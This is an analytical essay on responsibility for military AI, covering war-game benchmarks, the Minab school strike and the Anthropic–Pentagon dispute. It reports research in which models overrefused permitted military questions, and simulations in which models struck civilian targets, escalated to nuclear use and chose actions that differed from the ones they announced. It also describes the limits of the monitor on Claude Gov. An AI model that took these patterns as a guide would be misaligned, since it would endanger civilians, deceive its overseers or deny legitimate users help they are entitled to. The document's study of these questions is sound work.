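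Within the army, the data scientists knew about the civil defence workers in the training data, while the targeting officers knew that the cut-off had moved. If the sources are right, the most useful people to question are those who defined "Hamas operative", those who authorised each change to the cut-off, and those who decided that a 90 percent result made further checks unnecessary. An officer who had 20 seconds per name is still accountable for each approval, but had the least influence over how many of the names were wrong.

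Generals may not have made all the important decisions. One of Abraham's sources said that, entirely on his own initiative, he had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when suspects came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision, and said that people at senior levels did not make such decisions. An inquiry would have to question both him and whoever gave him the power to make that choice alone.

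Such an inquiry would need the labelling instructions, each version of the training data, a dated record of the cut-offs, and the sheets on which staff marked the sample right or wrong. These records could show whether the army meant the system to carry a particular priority. An order to lower the cut-off because the list had run out would show that the army deliberately prioritised finding more targets over making fewer mistakes. Someone might have included the civil defence workers in the training data to get more targets, or might have copied a payroll without thinking about who was on it. When a company builds the software, as Palantir did with Maven, investigators also have to find out whether the company or the armed force chose each label and cut-off.

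## Whether different makers' models give different military advice

An armed force that wants a language model for its headquarters can choose among several makers. A maker's outlook matters mainly if the models give different advice. In that case, buying a model is also a decision about the use of force, and the buyer may have to answer for it. Researchers have compared models in simulated wars and crises.

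### Choosing targets in an invented war

Most of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. The study tested five models, all now obsolete: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The GPT-4 version without post-training chose the most severe actions, which suggests that makers' post-training restrains models in such games.

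*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the method to the choice of targets, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

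Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as crossing a legal red line because they conflict with the principle of distinction. Strikes on dual-use sites were counted separately because they may be lawful. To measure tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. The number was 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital.

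| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama crossed the red line in significantly more simulations than either of the other two models. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes, and no models differed significantly in the number of dual-use strikes. Llama's dual-use and civilian strikes carried an average of 28.4 expected deaths, compared with 17.6 for Gemini's. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

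Gemini's 27 civilian strikes all came from five simulations, or about five in each, and Llama also averaged about five in the simulations where it made any. The models differed mainly in how often they struck civilian targets at all, and much less in how many they hit when they did. Civilian strikes were also a small share of all actions. Each simulation had 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions per turn for 14 turns, and about 1.4 percent of Llama's were civilian strikes. An officer who tried out a few dozen recommendations might not see a civilian strike among them.

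The list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half the actions were strikes. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a 2024 war game between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

### Hundreds of policy questions

Models are easier to compare on a benchmark, where they all get the same questions, than in a game that develops differently each time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the US military. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void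 and must either accept the existing border or send troops to occupy the disputed area. Swapping in different countries turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions.

The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The models differed by more than chance only on escalation. Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude were among the most restrained. Gemini often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing. When the researchers added the option of threatening force, Gemini mostly chose that, so a buyer who had seen only one version of the test would have misjudged the model.

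In August 2026 the same two organisations published a test of newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios on nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons to test four American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) and four Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B). Each model answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time.

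In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent of its answers and GLM in 23 percent. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 percent. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but only ten did on arms control and none on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons.

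### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

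At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

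The differences between the models rest on few games. Counting both sides when a model played itself, each model made 14 appearances, and the percentages correspond to 12 for Claude, 11 for Gemini and 9 for GPT-5.2. Deadlines mattered more than which model was playing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, so a buyer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

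### Advice that depends on the country

Drinkall found little regional bias. Moving the war to another region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, but it did affect dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini made 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while Llama made 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. Ten simulations per model in each region may be too few to detect smaller effects. The countries also had no real names, so the results don't show how models treat particular states.

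The benchmarks used the names of real countries. In the 2025 test by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time when there were two options. No model did so for China, India or Russia. In the nuclear test, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea.

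A Chinese model and two American ones all tended to recommend force to Washington and London, so loyalty to the maker's home country does not explain this. The researchers suggest that the training data may be the source. If so, the models may have learned from accounts of how these governments have behaved, and would recommend the same behavior. Giving countries different advice can also be sound, since their forces and enemies differ. But two allies that ask the same model about the same crisis may get different answers because of their names, and neither would notice unless they compared answers.

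### Why refusals reveal most about the maker

A model can learn to recommend a blockade from the history books in its training data, even if nobody at the company thought about blockades. Those books contain few examples of refusing a request. Models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, when the maker decides which requests they should decline. Refusals are therefore the clearest sign of a maker's priorities, although the maker may not have intended every refusal. A model trained not to help bomb-makers may also refuse to help an army engineer who has to clear explosives from a road.

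FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. They separately counted evasive answers and blank replies; the blank replies probably came from filters outside the model. The table groups their results by maker and leaves out makers with only one model in the test.

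| Maker | Versions tested | Refused outright | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 87.3–97.3% | 1.5–12.5% |
| Amazon | 4 | 89.7–98.2% | 1.8–5.0% |
| Nvidia | 2 | 55.1–66.8% | 24.7–35.3% |
| Google | 6 | 48.9–60.3% | 38.0–48.4% |
| xAI | 4 | 41.6–83.3% | 16.6–58.1% |
| Meta | 2 | 42.7–52.5% | 43.9–54.3% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 33.5–45.1% | 39.2–46.6% |

Models from the same company had refusal rates within about 12 percentage points of one another, except for xAI's. Every OpenAI and Amazon model refused more often than any other company's models in the table. This is better evidence that the maker matters than the conflict tests provide, because those tests included at most three models from any one company.

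The refusal rates themselves call for more caution than the differences between models. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and gains if general-purpose ones look unusable, and the veterans deliberately wrote questions that models were likely to refuse. Refusals are rare on other material. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military rules, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7 percent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1 percent. However, the refusals tended to be on high-consequence questions, where an officer would most need an answer. In the 2025 foreign policy test, the highest refusal rate on the two-option escalation questions was just over 4 percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet advising Russia.

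Refusal rates vary with a model's version and settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent of the veterans' questions when it answered directly and 83.3 percent when it reasoned in writing first. OpenAI's rate rose from 87.3 percent for GPT-4.1 to 95.2 percent for GPT-5.2. Apart from refusals, 12.8 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were blank. The company hosting a model can change the filters that block replies without retraining the model. The rates for public models are also a poor guide to special versions such as Claude Gov. Refusals have come up in the court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon, where it would matter which version refused.

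A company that builds on another maker's model can also inherit that maker's priorities, even when it is trying to build something for soldiers. EdgeRunner gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b further training for military work, but the resulting model still refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions, compared with 97 percent for the original.

### Whether the maker explains the differences

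A difference between two models' averages may not be visible in any single answer. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. Suppose an officer puts one question to both GLM and ERNIE, and that their average rates of 23 and 8 percent hold for every question. GLM alone would recommend a nuclear threat or strike 21 percent of the time, and ERNIE alone 6 percent. In the other 73 percent of cases, the two would agree on whether to recommend one. The effect of choosing one model over the other would therefore be visible over a long campaign, but an inquiry into a particular strike could seldom be sure that a rival's model would have advised differently.

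Models from one maker can also differ as much as models from rivals. In the 2025 benchmark, Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than its larger one when there were three options. ERNIE and GLM, the two extremes in the nuclear benchmark, are both Chinese. These results show no clear sign of either Meta's outlook or China's.

The recommendations also don't consistently follow what the makers say they value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the more restrained models in the 2025 benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons more often than its rivals in Payne's games. Anthropic wants its models to avoid serious harm, but playing a ruthless leader in a game harms nobody, so the result doesn't show that the training failed. Google's models made the fewest civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations, but one of them deliberately started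 an all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The tests differed and used different versions of the models, which is a reason not to speak of "Claude's" or "Gemini's" attitude to war.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 held back in games without deadlines because OpenAI's raters had rewarded peaceful language. If so, its restraint was an inherited priority that time pressure could override. The guess is plausible, but Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

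Even the models' refusals don't match their makers' public positions on military work. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, as Drinkall notes, but its public models refused nearly all of the veterans' questions. Anthropic's models refused far fewer, though the company is better known for restricting military use.

### From games to staff work

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model to summarise reports or draft plans than to play a president. The models in these tests could not consult a lawyer or ask for better intelligence, and nobody reviewed their choices. They were also public versions, not ones adapted for classified use.

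The results also depend on whether researchers count single answers or whole games. In the nuclear benchmark, no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers, whereas nearly every one of Payne's games included it. But a game contained about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include some. Part of the remaining gap may come from the games themselves, in which each model competed against an opponent and could lose its position.

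Some features of the tests resemble military planning. Jensen and colleagues note in their nuclear benchmark that planners prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare, much like a test's list of options. Drinkall notes that the Pentagon's Thunderforge project uses language models to draft plans and play them out in war games. The rise in expected deaths over a simulation is therefore a reason to test long planning sessions as well as single questions. However, none of the conflict tests gave a model an outdated target record and a newer photograph of the same site, which would have been the closest match to the mistake at Minab.

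### What a buyer could find out

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. His results don't support so strong a claim, since most of the differences involving Gemini and GPT-4o could have been due to chance. But a buyer should still try to find out how much legal and moral risk each model carries.

A buyer can learn from published results which weaknesses to look for, but not whether the version on offer has them. To find out, the buyer can test that version, with the integrator's instructions, on invented cases that resemble the buyer's own work. It should put each case to the model several times, varying the country, the deadline and the order of the options. It should also check whether the model refuses requests that its staff will make. These tests don't require the maker's training data, but they won't show why the model has a tendency.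 Only the maker could say whether it already knew of the fault.

A test that finds no faults can still miss a rare one. If a fault occurs in 1 percent of cases, a test of 300 independent cases has about a 5 percent chance of missing it entirely. A fault at that rate could affect about ten targets on a day like the first of the war with Iran, when American forces hit more than 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a buyer would need about 30,000 cases without a fault. The cases would have to differ, because repeating one question reveals little about how a model will answer another. Writing that many would take work, but Jensen and colleagues collected more than 380,000 answers for a research paper, so a defence ministry should be able to test on this scale.

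## What Anthropic and the Pentagon could know and control when Claude was used against Iran

Claude was part of the targeting software in the American war against Iran. Anthropic trained the model, Palantir connected it to military data, Central Command's staff used the resulting system, and the US government ordered the campaign. Unlike the simulated wars that researchers use to compare models, this war involved contracts, suppliers and a chain of command. The strike on the school at Minab is therefore a real test of the conditions for blame, which are causation, foresight and control.

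### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project led to the Maven Smart System.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Models trained to recognise objects in images put a yellow box around a possible target, and a user checks the label. Maven can then propose and rank ways to strike the target, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

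Palantir is Maven's main integrator, but the US government, its customer, also built part of the system. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the Pentagon's maps and imagery, produced computer-vision models for Maven, while the Pentagon's AI office managed the text functions.

### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude reached Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, and CSIS writes that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language functions since then. Staff can use these functions to ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants and build new tools without writing code.

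Reports differ on what Claude did in the war. Citing two unnamed people, The Washington Post reported that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude gives no direct targeting recommendations and mainly helps the other parts of Maven work together. Much of Maven is older than any language model, but the article's account of Claude's own role relies on another journalist, Shashank Joshi of The Economist.

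These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Post's sentence describes the combined system, so it doesn't show which part suggested a target. Staff can also build their own tools on Claude, so one team might use it to summarise reports and another to sort a list of targets.

None of this shows that Claude chose the school, or even that anyone asked it about the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg blamed over-reliance on the AI in Maven but did not name Claude. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls Claude "reportedly" involved, but software generated the entry from news coverage, so it adds no evidence.

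### The strike and the death toll

The United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the missiles that hit the school on 28 February were aimed at the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Central Command itself had created the coordinates from the outdated data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

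Anyone who checked could have corrected the data. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls beside a soccer pitch, as the Los Angeles Times reports. American planners keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, so an accurate entry should have protected the school.

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International reported more than 150, including at least 120 children, according to The Next Web.

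Other sources give higher totals. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports more than 165, and Gulf News cites Iranian state media's figure of 168. Klare gives over 170 and Defense One 175. The writer Kevin Baker puts the toll between 175 and 180. ARY News reports 168 pupils and 14 teachers, which makes 182, but it may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of pupils.

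The three highest figures date from March, before the prosecutor's count. The UN mission's numbers fit that count. It attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them at Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for the school strike. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources within the Iranian regime had confirmed any number (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The research group Airwars has since published the names and ages of the dead, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

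### Baker's case against blaming Claude

In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (The Guardian, 26 March), Baker (2026) argues that the bombing happened because some people failed to update a database and others built a targeting system fast enough to make that failure lethal, and that the debate about Claude missed this. The AI that mattered was older software for recognising objects and combining sensor data. Palantir added a language model only in late 2024, to let analysts search and summarise reports, and Baker says that it does not detect targets or choose weapons.

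His best evidence is that armed forces made the same mistake long before language models existed. During the Kosovo war in 1999, American planners had a street address for a Yugoslav supply office and used three outdated maps to estimate its location. The strike hit the Chinese embassy instead and killed three journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not show it. Several reviews had approved the target, each relying on the one before. An analyst called headquarters with doubts that night, but he could not name a specific danger to civilians, and the strike went ahead.

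Baker also blames speed. He cites an American air force officer's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that shifts led by more cautious British officers had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also followed stricter rules, so the study cannot show that a slower pace alone made the difference. By 2024, the goal in army exercises with Maven was for a team of 20 to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which left each person 72 seconds per decision. At that rate, Baker writes, nobody would look up the school online, although it was on Google Maps.

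But that rate was a goal for an exercise, and a former official whom Baker quotes said the building had been on a target list for years. Haste in February can explain why the last check failed, but not why nobody corrected the entry earlier, when there was no hurry. This supports Baker's claim about human choices but weakens his claim about speed.

Baker is more confident about Claude than his evidence allows. He acknowledges that he worked from product demonstrations, conferences and instructional material. Those sources can show what Palantir designed the software to do, but not what Central Command's staff asked it in February. Claude may also be relevant to his argument if it sped up targeting. In a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS, an unnamed official at the geospatial agency said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from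 computer vision. If that is even roughly right and a fast system made the old error lethal, Claude may have contributed even if it processed no information about the school.

Contributing to the pace of a campaign is a weak basis for blame, because fuel trucks do that too. A stronger claim against Anthropic would need evidence that someone consulted Claude about the site and that its answer kept the site on the target list. The analyst's 2019 note, the one record that could have corrected the entry, was outside the main targeting database, so Claude may never have had access to it.

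### What Anthropic could see and stop

The best evidence on Anthropic's position comes from its lawsuit against the Pentagon, most of which it won on 27 August 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Many of them rest on statements by Anthropic's own staff, but the government had a strong reason to challenge those statements because it had first claimed that the company could tamper with models in use. It later dropped that claim.

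The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or change an answer.

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The model does not change by itself, so Anthropic can correct a fault only by training a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement before use, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

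Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these terms. The court describes these limits for Claude Gov models in general, not for Maven in particular, but Maven presumably ran one of those models.

Anthropic could ask its partners how the military had used Claude, but asking was risky. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. The question alarmed the Pentagon. An official later cited what was probably the same conversation as one reason to call Anthropic a security risk, although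 Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

Anthropic therefore exercised almost all its control before delivery, by deciding how to train the model, what to test and whether to sell it. By the day of the strike, it no longer had full control over whether to sell. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

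Anthropic could foresee problems that it could not prevent. It knew that Claude ran on classified military networks through a partner that built targeting software. In January, Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and the company said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An executive who knew this could also foresee that hurried officers might rely too much on a summary. The public does not know whether Anthropic ever tested how Claude handles outdated target records. If it did and found that Claude treated them as accurate, it had a duty to warn the Pentagon.

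Anthropic's ignorance of how the Pentagon used Claude also resulted partly from the deal it accepted. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, so secrecy alone did not rule out a contract that let a few cleared employees learn of serious incidents. The Pentagon might have refused such a term, leaving Anthropic to decide whether to sell Claude without it.

### Amodei's two statements

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the strike terrible but said that this use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies. He said that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", and that he thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle.

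The objection is mostly right. Anthropic could not observe Central Command's procedures, so it could not see for itself whether a person made the decision. Amodei may have had other reasons for his belief, since Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets and Admiral Cooper had said publicly that they did so in Iran. But in that case he was repeating the customer's account, which Anthropic could not vouch for because it had no independent evidence.

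Even if a person made the final decision, Claude could still have influenced it. The contract banned lethal autonomous warfare, but an officer's approval could keep a strike within that policy whether the officer had studied the file for an hour or for a few seconds. If Claude had summarised a long file and left out a line about a new wall, its summary would have helped cause the decision, even though a human made it. Nothing suggests that this happened at Minab, but Amodei could not rule it out.

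### Palantir, Central Command and the government

As the integrator, Palantir was much closer to the operation than Anthropic was. Its staff worked at Central Command's headquarters and could have noticed that officers expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government kept the main responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. A company that knows this has a reason to correct its users, even if the contract does not require it to.

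After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work cited by the Los Angeles Times. So Palantir could have built such a check before the strike, at least if its customer had asked for one. This doesn't prove that it was at fault for not doing so. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. The check might also have missed the school if it had no access to the 2019 note.

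Central Command's operators could have stopped the strike by comparing the file with recent imagery. Defense One infers that targeting moved too fast for them to do this. Each operator's blame depends on what was in the file they saw, how long they had and whether checking the imagery was their job. Someone who knew the intelligence was years old had less excuse than someone who saw only a finished list.

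Cooper, as commander, probably knew nothing about this building. But he could have known how old the intelligence on his targets was, and he could have required new checks on the oldest entries or asked Washington for more time. Officials told Bloomberg that staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm did not review the site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to keep them out of planning. Whoever made that decision had more control over the outcome than the operators did.

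The US government had the most knowledge and the most control, but its knowledge was scattered across unconnected systems. An individual officer can plead ignorance because of this, but it is a poor excuse for the government, which could have connected the systems, kept the civilian-harm teams at full strength or delayed the first strikes.

The UN mission went further and found that the United States attacked while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite imagery and video. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is much lower than a criminal court's. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. A prosecutor would need the Pentagon's files to show which officials were aware of the risk.

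### Who holds the records

In March, Hegseth promised to share the truth about the strike once investigators found it. A general from outside Central Command is leading the investigation, but Cooper ordered it, and it should examine his own decisions. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the results, according to ABC News. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July another group of senators demanded the findings within a week.

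By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would stay secret until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the report complete, and it says the investigation is continuing.

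A finished report may leave out what Claude did, because investigators would have to look for that separately. The table lists records that would help, though some may not exist.

| Record | Who could produce it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to Claude and its answers | The Pentagon or Palantir | Whether staff consulted Claude about the site and what it told them |
| Claude Gov's risk scores | The Pentagon or its suppliers | Whether the monitor rated a relevant prompt as risky, but not what Claude answered |
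| Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic | Whether the maker knew that Claude trusted outdated records |
| Tests before deployment | The Pentagon and cloud companies | Whether anyone tried Claude on conflicting or outdated intelligence |
| The site's history in Maven | The Pentagon or Palantir | Who approved each stage and how long they took |
| The analyst's remarks from 2019 | The Pentagon | Who could have learned that the building had changed |
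| The Maven contracts | The Pentagon and Palantir | Who had to check the age of the data |

Anthropic could disclose everything it has without showing whether Claude played any part in the strike. Only the prompts and Claude's answers could show that, and the Pentagon and Palantir probably hold them. If nobody kept them, the people who ran a targeting system without such a log would have to explain why.

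## Who may set the system's limits

On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for two purposes. The dispute over contract terms was also about whose values a military system should reflect.

### "Any lawful use"

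Hegseth set out the government's position in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the department's contracts for AI services. The term lets the armed forces use a model for anything the law permits, even if the maker's usage policy forbids it. It does not change what post-training has taught the model to refuse.

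The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon.

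Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it was defending its own values as well as reporting what it knew about the model.

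On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

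Trump issued his order the next day. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced the designation. He formally made it on 3 March under two statutes. He also barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no basis in law.

### The case for elected authority

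Michael complained that Anthropic had a "different policy preference" that was "baked into the model". In his memorandum recommending the designation, he warned that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.

The complaint rests on a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the rules on using force would depend partly on whose software a unit used. Those rules might also change without warning. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute,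 a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it depends on somebody checking the decision. The Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a use is lawful, often in secret. People under surveillance may never learn of it, so they cannot ask a court to stop it. Congress is elected too, and if it banned either use, "any lawful use" would no longer include it. Until then, the term leaves most hard cases to the executive.

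Michael was right that makers build priorities into their models, but changing suppliers replaces one maker's priorities with another's. Signing with a more willing company also does not guarantee a model that refuses less. OpenAI's public models refused far more of the veterans' military questions than Anthropic's did. A state that wants its own priorities in a model has to specify the training or do it itself, and then test the result.

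### The case for the maker's knowledge

A crane's manufacturer states its maximum load without claiming authority over the building site. Amodei described his limits in much the same way when he told the Pentagon in January that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. On this account, a limit is a warning about the product, and a customer who disagrees can compare test results with the manufacturer.

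The comparison works much better for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei worried mainly that AI would make surveillance far more effective than lawmakers had imagined, not that Claude would do it badly. That is a judgement about how much power a government should have, and knowing a model well gives a company no special authority to make it. Anthropic can still decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, and even Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business.

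A limit based on reliability should also end once the system is reliable enough. If tests showed that a later model could tell soldiers from civilians better than trained people can, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. It might have one, such as the view that a human should always make the decision to kill, but that would again be a matter of values.

The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. Michael wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations except through its usage policy. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Anthropic could see the exception as a concession,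 while a commander would see it as a requirement to phone a supplier in the middle of an attack. The two sides could avoid this problem by fixing the limits in advance and allowing no exceptions by telephone.

### Two courts and two statutes

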